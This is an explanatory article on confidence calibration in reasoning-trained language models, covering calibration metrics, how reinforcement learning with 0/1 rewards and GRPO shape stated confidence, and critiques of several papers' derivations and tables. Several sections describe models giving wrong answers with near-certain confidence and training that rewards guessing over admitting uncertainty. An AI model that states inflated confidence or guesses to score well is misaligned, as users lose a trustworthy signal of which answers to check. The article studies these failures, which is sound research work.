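# Self-verification and confidence calibration in reasoning-trained language models

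## What does it mean for a model to know when it is wrong, and how is that measured?

Confidence calibration is the agreement between a language model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Self-verification is a model's judgement of whether its own solution is correct. Both matter in practice for reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought (the text in which the model works through a problem) before the final answer. Users cannot check every answer, so they need some sign of which ones to check.

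Suppose a user asks a reasoning model how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. The model counts 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and adds them to get 53. Then it writes "wait, let me check", recounts both lists, gets 33 and 20 again, and answers 53 with 95% confidence. The right answer is 47, because the six multiples of 15 appear in both lists and were counted twice.

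That exchange is an illustration, but real models produce similar text. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) sorts the sentences of reasoning traces into categories, and one category consists of sentences that open with "Wait," "Hold on" or "Let me double-check" and only reassess the previous step. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Damani, Puri and colleagues, gives a real example of a confident wrong answer. A model they had trained to reason named Laurence C. Smith as the winner of a 2018 oceanography award, with a confidence of 100, but the winner was Annick Bricaud.

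Published measurements conflict on whether reasoning training makes a model better at recognising errors like these. Much of the conflict arises because researchers measure different things under the same name.

### Reasoning models and how developers train them

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are the early well-known reasoning models. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chains of thought of reasoning models differ from those of instruct models, which are tuned to follow instructions but not trained in long reasoning. Reasoning models write longer chains of thought, in which they try alternatives, check candidate answers and abandon approaches that fail. Some models called reasoning models learned to do this through distillation, in which developers train one model on reasoning traces that another model wrote. One example is R1-Distill-Qwen-32B,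 which appears in many calibration experiments. Results on distilled models are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

The training at issue is mostly reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a question, a program compares the answer with a reference answer, and the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A common algorithm for turning those rewards into an update is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question it samples a group of answers and scores each one against the group's mean. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, write the score, called the advantage, as follows, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero:

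$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $\bar{R}$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma_R$ is its standard deviation. If two answers in a group of eight are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and that of the wrong attempts less likely. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing.

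Approval-based training relies on people's judgement instead of a checking program. Raters compare or score a model's responses, and developers usually train a reward model to predict those ratings, then train the language model to score well on it. The usual form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which can damage the calibration of a model's token probabilities. Most instruct models have had some form of RLHF, and they are the usual baseline for reasoning models. Differences between the two therefore often reflect both models' training histories, and RLHF may already have changed the baseline's calibration.

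### Four abilities that go by one name

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, give the standard definition of calibration, which is that among all answers to which a model assigns confidence $p$, a share $p$ should be correct. The divisibility error therefore doesn't prove that the model is miscalibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in twenty of the answers to which it assigns 95% confidence.

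Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, so only the order of the scores matters. A model that gives every right answer 60% confidence and every wrong one 55% discriminates perfectly, although both numbers are far from the actual accuracies of 100% and 0%. A model can also be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, as the worked example below shows. *CALIBER* (2026) calls calibration "absolute calibration" and discrimination "failure prediction".

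Detection means judging a finished solution. The experimenter gives the model a problem and a worked answer, then asks for a verdict. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) uses a prompt of this kind to obtain a confidence score. If a solution wrongly adds 33 and 20, a model that detects errors well would reject the answer 53, or at least give it a low score.

Correction goes one step further and replaces 53 with 47. Detection and correction can each happen without the other. A model may recognise a gap in a proof without knowing how to fill it, or it may rerun a problem and reach a different answer without having found anything wrong with the old one. To separate the two, Mei and colleagues gave a fresh copy of the model its earlier reasoning and asked for flaws and a revised confidence, but not for a new answer.

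Text that looks like checking is weak evidence that a model has any of these abilities. *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?* (2025) includes an annotation prompt that lists self-verification, such as "Let me double-check that calculation", separately from backtracking, which means noting a mistake and changing course. A check that finds no mistake, such as the recount of 33 and 20, can therefore still be labelled self-verification.

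### Where researchers read confidence

The most common source of a confidence estimate is the model's own statement, called verbalized confidence. Researchers prompt the model for a number from 0 to 100 or for a phrase. Yoon and colleagues, for example, offered ten labelled ranges from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". This method takes little extra computation and works on any model. It is often the only option because companies that sell closed reasoning models generally do not expose the underlying probabilities, as Mei and colleagues noted in 2025.

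Where those probabilities are available, researchers can compute token-probability confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that it writes, and Damani and colleagues average these over the tokens of the final answer. This measure is less informative for models that reason first, because the chain of thought usually already contains the answer, and the model is nearly certain to copy it whether or not it is right. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) demonstrates the effect in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. When the model reasoned and answered again with an earlier answer and its reasoning still in view, the probability of the answer rose close to 1 after one round, with no gain in accuracy.

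Consistency is the share of repeated samples that reach the same answer. If seven of ten attempts at the divisibility problem give 53, the confidence in 53 is 70%. Measuring consistency requires no access to the model's internals, but it multiplies the compute needed, and ten samples can only give confidence in steps of 10 percentage points. It also gives high confidence in a wrong answer when a model repeats the same mistake. If the model failed to account for the overlap in all ten attempts, its confidence would be 100%.

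Researchers can also examine a model's hidden states, the internal activations from which it computes its next token. They usually train a probe, a small classifier, on activations from answers already marked right or wrong. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about correctness, but not that the model uses this information when it states its confidence.

### Three metrics and a worked example

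Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. The researcher sorts $N$ answers into groups, or bins, by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the bins' sizes:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. Zero is perfect.

The Brier score works answer by answer. With $c_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, and $z_i$ equal to 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, it is the mean squared difference between them:

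$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and the score depends on calibration and discrimination together.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With $n_+$ right answers and $n_-$ wrong ones, one can compute it by comparing every right answer with every wrong one:

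$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs where the right answer has higher confidence} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{n_+ \, n_-}$$

AUROC depends on how ties are counted. The formula printed in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) counts only strict wins, so a model that always states the same confidence would score 0 instead of 0.5. Ties are frequent because models often state round numbers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence was a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of reports from non-reasoning chat models and 61.1% of those from reasoning models. AUROC ignores the scale of the scores, so *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it to compare stated confidence with agreement between samples, two signals whose values do not mean the same thing.

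Two models might each answer the same 100 questions and get 60 right. Model A reports 90% confidence in every answer. Model B reports 90% confidence in 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 20% in the other 40, of which 6 are right.

All of Model A's answers fall in one bin, where confidence is 0.90 and accuracy is 0.60, so its ECE is 0.30. Its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5.

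In Model B's 90% bin, 54 of 60 answers are right, which matches the stated confidence exactly. Its 20% bin has an accuracy of 15%, a gap of 0.05 on 40% of the answers, so the ECE is 0.02. The squared errors add up to 10.6 over the 100 answers, for a Brier score of 0.106. To calculate AUROC, each of the 60 right answers is paired with each of the 40 wrong ones, which gives 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,836 of them (54 × 34), and 528 are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is (1,836 + 264) / 2,400 = 0.875.

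After more training, Model A answers 90 of the 100 questions correctly, and it still writes 90% every time.

| | Right answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 60 | 0.02 | 0.106 | 0.875 |
| Model A, improved | 90 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.5 |

The improved Model A is perfectly calibrated, but only because its accuracy rose to match its unchanged confidence. That calibration is useful for estimating how many errors a batch of answers will contain, but it does not help a user identify which ten answers are wrong. It is also no evidence that the model has learned to recognise its mistakes.

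The Brier score does not avoid this problem. Improved Model A scores 0.09, better than Model B's 0.106. Allan Murphy's standard decomposition expresses the Brier score as calibration error (called reliability), minus a term for how far accuracy differs between confidence levels (resolution), plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. Model B's score is 0.001 − 0.135 + 0.24 = 0.106, and Improved Model A's is 0 − 0 + 0.09 = 0.09. Improved Model A scores better despite having zero resolution, because its 90% accuracy makes the last term small.

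### When higher accuracy passes for self-knowledge

Damani and colleagues trained a real model that closely resembles Model A. They used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 15,000 mathematics problems, then tested it on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K. Compared with the base model, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 90.6%, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.22 to 0.05, and the Brier score fell from 0.24 to 0.09. But AUROC went from 0.52 to 0.47, and both values were within the margin of error of chance. The confidence scores were also collected differently. The base model wrote its confidence as part of its response, whereas for the RLVR model the experimenters appended a sentence about confidence and had the model fill in the number.

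A second model in the same work was trained by RLVR on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. It was right on 12.4% of SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, with an ECE of 0.88. It scored 39.5% on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, with an ECE of 0.60, 63.0% on HotpotQA itself, with an ECE of 0.37, and 90.8% on CommonsenseQA, with an ECE of 0.09. Accuracy and ECE add up to almost exactly 1 each time because the model gives near-certain confidence for every answer. AUROC was 0.50 on all four datasets. The model would look well calibrated if tested only on CommonsenseQA, a result Damani and colleagues describe as "deceptively strong calibration".

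Larger commercial models show a milder version of this pattern. Mei and colleagues tested four reasoning models released between December 2024 and February 2025 on five benchmarks. They measured calibration from the confidence each model stated, then correlated each model's accuracy with its ECE across the benchmarks. The correlation was −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, close to −1 for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and weakest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at −0.69. Mei and colleagues also infer that if a model's confidence is always high, its ECE falls whenever its accuracy rises. So when reasoning models are found to be well calibrated on easy benchmarks and badly calibrated on hard ones, the difference may mostly reflect the difficulty of the benchmarks.

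ECE can also hide differences between confidence signals that do not come from accuracy. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compares stated and internal confidence for the same predictions of a two-billion-parameter model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on clean images. Plots of accuracy against confidence look the same for both signals, but AUROC is 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for internal confidence. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ECEs between 0.036 and 0.043 for stated, internal and sampling-based confidence, although agreement between samples had more than double the resolution of stated confidence. The near-tie in ECE is approximate because the pooled figures cover somewhat different questions for each signal. Training that directly rewards calibration can also lower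 ECE without raising AUROC, as Wang and colleagues found when they applied one such method to Qwen3-8B.

How confidence is read from the model matters as much as which metric is used. For the HotpotQA-trained model's answers to HotpotQA, token probabilities gave the highest AUROC, at 0.72, compared with 0.55 from a linear probe and 0.50 from stated confidence. For the mathematics-trained model, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems, the probe was highest at 0.65, compared with 0.52 from token probabilities and 0.47 from stated confidence. Wording alone can change ECE so much that two teams testing the same model on the same questions could publish values that differ by a factor of four. Yoon and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had an ECE of 0.042 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, when it chose among their ten labelled ranges, and 0.184 when it wrote a bare number.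 Accuracy barely changed, and AUROC rose slightly.

A drop in ECE can count as better self-knowledge only if researchers also report discrimination or compare models with similar accuracy. Yoon and colleagues did both. They chose TriviaQA and NonambigQA, two sets of short factual questions, because long reasoning adds little accuracy on them. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 had a lower ECE than its instruct counterpart GLM-4 (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). Higher accuracy cannot explain these differences, because GLM-Z1 was 7 percentage points less accurate than GLM-4.

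AUROC also needs careful interpretation. On multiple-choice questions, Yoon and colleagues noticed that instruct models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it wasn't and they had to choose the nearest one. In a few comparisons, these two confidence levels were enough to raise AUROC above that of the reasoning model, although the cue came from the listed options. Training can also affect AUROC by changing which errors remain. If a model stops making obvious mistakes, the remaining ones are probably harder to tell from right answers, so AUROC could fall even though the model is no worse at judging any particular answer.

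## What does a reward for correct answers teach a model about its own certainty?

RLVR scores only a model's final answer, so anything the model learns about its own mistakes has to come through that score. There is a good argument that it could learn a lot this way. Suppose a model's first attempt is right on 60% of questions, and it then checks each attempt. It detects half of the wrong answers and fixes half of those, but it also changes 5% of the right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy rises to 67%. Chains of thought that contain such checks therefore get more reward on average, so GRPO makes them more likely, and the model should learn to check more often and more skilfully.

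Reasoning can remove errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and reached the right answer, 1. But R1 succeeded because it used a better method, which is different from recognising that an answer is wrong.

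The argument for checking is also limited because noticing an error earns a reward only if the model then corrects it. In the example above, the check exposes errors the model cannot fix on another 10% of questions. On those questions, it earns 0 whether it admits the problem or gives the wrong answer with complete confidence. GRPO also gives every token of an attempt the same advantage, as Bereket and Leskovec note in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), so a useless "let me check" in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem.

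The reward does encourage a model to choose well between candidate answers. A model that has written down both 53 and 47 earns more reward if it can tell which is more likely to be right. This requires only a relative judgement, so the model makes the same choice whether it rates the two answers at 30% and 20% or at 90% and 5%. A user would need the absolute numbers to know how far to trust the result.

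### The incentive to guess

RLVR's 0/1 reward is the same for a lucky guess as for a careful derivation. If the model has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 on average and saying "I don't know" earns 0. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that under 0/1 grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday has an expected score of 1/365. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

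Their argument is about benchmarks, and nine of the ten popular ones they reviewed use 0/1 grading. In 2026 Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a version of the argument in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The arithmetic is the same when the score is a training reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes the incentive to guess when uncertain as a key limitation of RLVR.

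GRPO with 0/1 rewards can discourage a model from saying "I don't know" but never directly reinforces it. An abstention scores 0, which can't be above the group's mean, so its advantage is never positive. Suppose a model guesses in seven of eight attempts, with a 20% chance of being right each time, and abstains in the eighth. There is a 79% chance that at least one guess is right, in which case the update makes abstaining less likely. If every guess is wrong, all eight attempts score the same and the question has no effect. A model may still keep some of the habit of abstaining from earlier training.

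The incentive changes if wrong answers cost something. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold $t$, stating it in the instructions, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention. A model whose chance of being right is $p$ then has an expected score for answering of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above $t$, so the model should answer above the threshold and abstain below it.

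| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at $p$ = 0.2 | Expected score at $p$ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary 0/1 grading) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7 | −1 |

(The 2025 preprint gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.) A model needs some estimate of its chance of success to follow this rule, but not under 0/1 grading, where the best policy is to answer every time.

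### Does RLVR force a model onto one line of reasoning?

The incentive to guess explains why a model might answer questions it should decline, but not why it would be confident in those answers. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) claim that overconfidence is a structural consequence of RLVR and offer two propositions in support.

They begin with the accuracy objective for a single question $x$, which is the total probability that the model assigns to correct responses:

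$$J_{\text{acc}} = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}^+} \pi(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes the complete response $y$, and $\mathcal{Y}^+$ is the set of responses that end in the right answer. The first proposition is that any model that maximises this objective puts all its probability on one response, unless the training also rewards variety. The proof treats the problem as a linear programme, whose maximum lies at a corner of the set of possible solutions. Each corner here is a distribution with all its probability on a single response.

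The proof shows that a corner is among the best solutions, but not that it is the only one. There are at least two correct ways to solve the divisibility problem from the previous section. A model can add 33 and 20 and subtract the 6 numbers it counted twice, or it can add to the 33 multiples of 3 only the 14 multiples of 5 that are not also multiples of 3. A model that alternates between the two methods always gets 47 and earns 1, exactly as much as a model that uses only one, so the objective doesn't require collapse onto one path. Ma and colleagues concede in their appendix that any distribution over correct responses achieves the same optimal value.

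Collapse may still happen, because a correct path that the model is already more likely to produce turns up in more samples and so gets more reinforcement than an equally correct but rarer one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* notes that, in practice, training for average reward can concentrate much of a model's probability on single outputs.

Even then, collapse onto a correct path does not harm calibration on that question, because the model is always right and its confidence is 1. The harm has to come from questions that the model gets wrong, which the proposition does not cover. Ma and colleagues argue informally that a model's probabilities change smoothly with its input, so a model that is nearly certain on a training question will also be nearly certain on similar questions, including some where the same reasoning fails. That is plausible, but they do not show how similar a new question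 must be or how often the reasoning would fail, so their argument does not establish how much overconfidence to expect.

A stronger argument starts from a large set of questions that look alike to the model, where the answer is A in 60% of cases and B in the other 40%. If the model answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, it is right on 52% of the questions (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Its token probabilities are perfectly calibrated, because answers given probability 0.6 are right 60% of the time and those given 0.4 are right 40% of the time. If it always answers A, it is right on 60% of the questions. The expected 0/1 reward is therefore highest when the model always answers A, with a probability close to 1. This raises accuracy by 8 percentage points, but ECE rises from 0 to 0.40 and AUROC falls from about 0.60 to 0.5.

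In this example, the best policy must collapse onto one answer, but not onto one line of reasoning. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), on systems that choose among a fixed set of options, predicts overconfidence from 0/1 rewards for the same reason. Such a reward is not a proper scoring rule, which is a score whose expected value is highest when the model reports its true probabilities. The effect applies to token-probability confidence and to consistency, because both measure how often the model would produce an answer. It need not apply to stated confidence, since a model could always answer A and still write "60%" next to it without losing any reward.

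### Do accuracy and calibration pull in opposite directions?

Ma and colleagues' second proposition is that improving accuracy and improving calibration conflict when a model is overconfident. They give each response $y$ a confidence score $\phi(y)$ between 0 and 1. The model's confidence on a question, $C$, is the average of $\phi$ over the responses it might write, and its accuracy, $A$, is the average of the 0/1 reward $R$. They assume that confident responses are right more often than doubtful ones, so the covariance of $R$ and $\phi$ is positive. The calibration objective is $-\ell(C, A)$, where $\ell$ is a loss that grows as confidence rises above accuracy.

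They then compare the gradients of the two objectives, which are the directions in which a small change to the model improves each one fastest. Their measure of agreement between the directions is an inner product, which is negative when a step that helps one objective hurts the other. They obtain

$$\langle \nabla J_{\text{acc}}, \nabla J_{\text{cal}} \rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial C}\,\text{Cov}(R, \phi)$$

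For an overconfident model this is negative. Intuitively, one way to lower average confidence is to write fewer high-confidence responses, but those are also the most likely to be right.

However, the calibration loss depends on accuracy $A$ as well as confidence $C$, and changing the model changes both. The derivation in the appendix differentiates the loss with respect to $C$ but leaves out the term for $A$. In effect, it holds accuracy fixed, even though it is meant to show how calibration interacts with accuracy.

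The missing term matters. Take squared error, $\ell = (C - A)^2$, which satisfies the conditions of the proposition. With both terms included, and with the same identity that Ma and colleagues use to turn gradients into covariances, the inner product becomes

$$2\,(C - A)\,\bigl[\text{Var}(R) - \text{Cov}(R, \phi)\bigr]$$

The covariance cannot exceed the variance, because $R$ is either 0 or 1 and $\phi$ lies between them. The result is therefore positive for an overconfident model, and the conflict disappears. Suppose accuracy is 0.6 and average confidence is 0.90, averaging 0.92 on right responses and 0.87 on wrong ones. The variance is then 0.24 and the covariance is 0.012. The published formula gives −0.007, and the complete one gives about +0.137. Raising the accuracy of an overconfident model brings accuracy closer to confidence, as happened with Model A in the previous section.

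Leaving the term out can be justified, because someone who wants calibration to improve through better confidence, and not merely through higher accuracy, may have good reason to hold accuracy fixed. On that reading, the proposition means that lowering confidence by changing which responses a model writes tends to reduce accuracy. This narrower claim applies less strongly to stated confidence, since a model can keep its reasoning and answer and change only the number at the end. Ma and colleagues' training method, DCPO, relies on that possibility by giving the reasoning and the stated confidence separate rewards. Even when the inner product of the two gradients is negative, some change to the model improves both objectives unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

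### What GRPO did to the confidence of Qwen3-8B

Ma and colleagues also ran an experiment, using GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a 0/1 reward. They switched off the model's long-reasoning mode and capped responses at 3,000 tokens, so the experiment tests RLVR on short reasoning, not on the long chains of thought typical of reasoning models.

During training, the model's mean token-probability confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the bins where confidence is higher than accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The paper introduces PCE because ECE can fall simply as a result of rising accuracy. Its text gives these PCE figures as results on AIME24, a set of competition problems, but they match the average over five mathematics benchmarks in the main results. On AIME24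 alone, PCE rose from 0.431 to 0.505.

The five-benchmark averages also include confidence that the model stated when asked:

| Confidence reading | Model | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probability | After GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated | Before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
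| Stated | After GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

The claim that RLVR worsened calibration holds only for token probabilities measured by PCE. PCE improved for stated confidence, and ECE improved for both token probabilities and stated confidence. AUROC fell for both, and for stated confidence it ended close to chance. AUROC should have risen if the training had taught the model to recognise its errors.

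Some of these numbers are hard to reconcile. As defined in the paper, PCE sums a subset of the terms in ECE, so it can't be larger than ECE. Yet after GRPO, PCE is 0.362 and ECE is 0.248. Perhaps Ma and colleagues divided by the number of answers in the overconfident bins instead of the number of all answers, in which case PCE can rise just because the mix of bins changes. ECE also can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. With confidence above 0.98 and accuracy of 60.4%, that gap is at least 0.376, which is larger than the reported ECE of 0.248. The confidence curve and the calibration errors must come from different answers or different calculations.

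Another difficulty is that Ma and colleagues define confidence as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. For a response of 500 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each, that product would be less than 0.01, so an average of 0.88 suggests either very predictable text or some adjustment for length. The product also depends on how predictable the wording is, not only on how sure the model is of the answer. The model that alternates between two correct solutions to the divisibility problem would have a confidence of at most 0.5 in each, although it is never wrong. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GRPO makes a model's output more predictable, but weaker evidence about how sure the model is that its answers are right.

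### When GRPO itself inflates confidence

The training algorithm can make a model overconfident even when the reward penalizes overconfidence. Bereket and Leskovec showed this with outcomes that depend partly on chance. Their models stated the probability of an event, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability they gave the actual outcome. This is a proper scoring rule. If an event has a 70% chance, stating 0.70 earns −0.61 on average and stating 0.99 earns −1.39, so an overconfident model should lose reward.

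Bereket and Leskovec's synthetic test had 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own hidden rate of "yes" outcomes. For each category, the model learned only how often to output each of 99 possible probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99. Under GRPO, it ended up outputting 0.99 for every category with a true rate above one half and 0.01 for every category below it, which gave an ECE of 0.239. When they stopped dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation, and changed nothing else, ECE fell to 0.002 and AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.82. Accuracy stayed at 0.75 because it depends only on which side of one half the prediction falls.

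They then trained Qwen3-4B on results from a large gene-editing experiment. Given a gene to suppress and a list of 15 marker genes, the model had to state the probability that suppressing the gene would strongly affect the pattern of activity the markers describe. They tested the model on suppressed genes that had not appeared in training.

| Training algorithm | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
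| GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.036 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.040 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

RLOO and PPO, two other reinforcement learning algorithms, do not divide by the group's standard deviation. Their results show that reinforcement learning can produce calibrated predictions. However, Bereket and Leskovec tested GRPO at the same late point in training as the other algorithms, even though its reward on validation data had begun to fall early. Stopping GRPO's training sooner might have given a less extreme figure.

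Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model samples a group of two predictions, 0.7 and 0.8. If the event happens, 0.8 scores better by 0.13, and if it doesn't, 0.8 scores worse by 0.41. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantage of 0.8 is half the difference, +0.067 or −0.203, which averages to −0.014 over many trials, so the update correctly favours 0.7. Dividing by the standard deviation turns every advantage in a group of two into +1 or −1, so the large loss counts no more than the small gain. The average for 0.8 becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and the update favours the overconfident prediction. The same calculation favours 0.99 over 0.98.

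For larger groups, Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximation to the average advantage of a prediction $\hat{p}$ when the true probability is $p$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{A}] \approx \frac{p\,(r_1 - \mu_1)}{\sigma_1} + \frac{(1-p)\,(r_0 - \mu_0)}{\sigma_0}$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward for $\hat{p}$ if the event happens, $\mu_1$ is the model's average reward in that case and $\sigma_1$ is the typical standard deviation within a group. The terms with subscript 0 are the same quantities when the event does not happen. The formula omits a small constant in each denominator. As predictions concentrate above one half, $\sigma_0$ becomes larger than $\sigma_1$, which shrinks the penalty for being confident and wrong. Predictions then move further up, which increases the imbalance and strengthens the bias. The calculated advantages show a similar bias when the reward is based on the Brier score, although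 Bereket and Leskovec did not train a model with that reward.

This result does not carry over directly to ordinary RLVR, where the reward depends on the answer and not on a stated probability. With 0/1 rewards, dividing by the standard deviation changes how much weight each question gets. In the earlier example with answers A and B, the standard deviation is the same whichever answer is right, so the division cannot change which one the update favours. The finding matters most for developers who add a reward for calibrated confidence and keep standard GRPO, since the algorithm may then undo some of the calibration the reward was meant to produce.

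### Ignoring confidence or pushing it upward

Whether ordinary RLVR should inflate stated confidence depends on how the expected reward changes with the number that the model writes. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, describe any such reward with two functions: $f(c)$ for a right answer stated with confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ for a wrong one. A model that is right with probability $p$ can expect

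$$E(c, p) = p\,f(c) + (1-p)\,g(c)$$

For RLVR, $f$ is always 1 and $g$ is always 0, so the expected reward is $p$ regardless of $c$. A model with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 on average whether it writes "20%" or "100%". Tan and colleagues therefore find that this reward has no bias towards overconfidence or underconfidence. They still place it at the overconfident end of their range of rewards, because it is the limit of a family that penalizes overstating confidence less than understating it.

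Adding even a small bonus for sounding sure would change this. If the reward were 1 for a right answer, plus $0.1c$ whether or not the answer is right, the expected reward would be $p + 0.1c$, and the best policy would be to state 100% confidence on every question. Approval-based training can work this way. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models inherit this preference.

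Stated confidence can change during training even if the reward ignores it. In Ma and colleagues' averages, accuracy and ECE for stated confidence add up to about 0.90 before GRPO and 0.95 after it. If the model was overconfident in nearly every bin, those sums are close to its average stated confidence, which would have risen by about 5 percentage points. The same parameters produce the answer and the stated confidence, so training that makes answers more predictable could also change the confidence. A 0/1 reward would neither require nor reverse such a change, so the effect could differ between models.

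## Are reasoning-trained models better calibrated than other models?

Reasoning models usually state better-calibrated confidence than instruct models from the same family, but it is much less clear that reinforcement learning is the cause. When researchers start from one model and add only reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), its confidence mostly stays too high and often separates right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

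### Six reasoning models and their instruct counterparts

Yoon and colleagues compared six open reasoning models, each with about 32 billion parameters, with instruct models from the same families. For example, they compared GLM-Z1 with GLM-4, and three other reasoning models with Qwen2.5-Instruct. Users can switch Qwen3's thinking mode on or off, so they compared the model with itself in the two modes. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets: TriviaQA, NonambigQA, and the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two hard multiple-choice sets. All the models received the same instructions to solve the problem, assess their confidence, and choose one of ten labelled confidence ranges.

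On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was better calibrated than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.042 compared with 0.129, although both answered about 72% of the questions correctly. The instruct model gave more than 80% of its answers a confidence in the top two ranges, centred on 85% and 95%. R1-Distill used more of the scale, but it rarely gave a confidence below 55%.

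Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model did better on every calibration metric in 33 of 36 comparisons, but their tables don't quite support that count. QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode have identical results to three decimal places on all six datasets, probably because one model's results were entered in the other's row. The tables also contain a fourth exception, on the mathematical part of MMLU-Pro, where R1-Distill had a slightly higher ECE than Qwen2.5-Instruct (0.105 against 0.094). Without QwQ and Qwen3, the reasoning model still did better on every metric in 20 of 24 comparisons.

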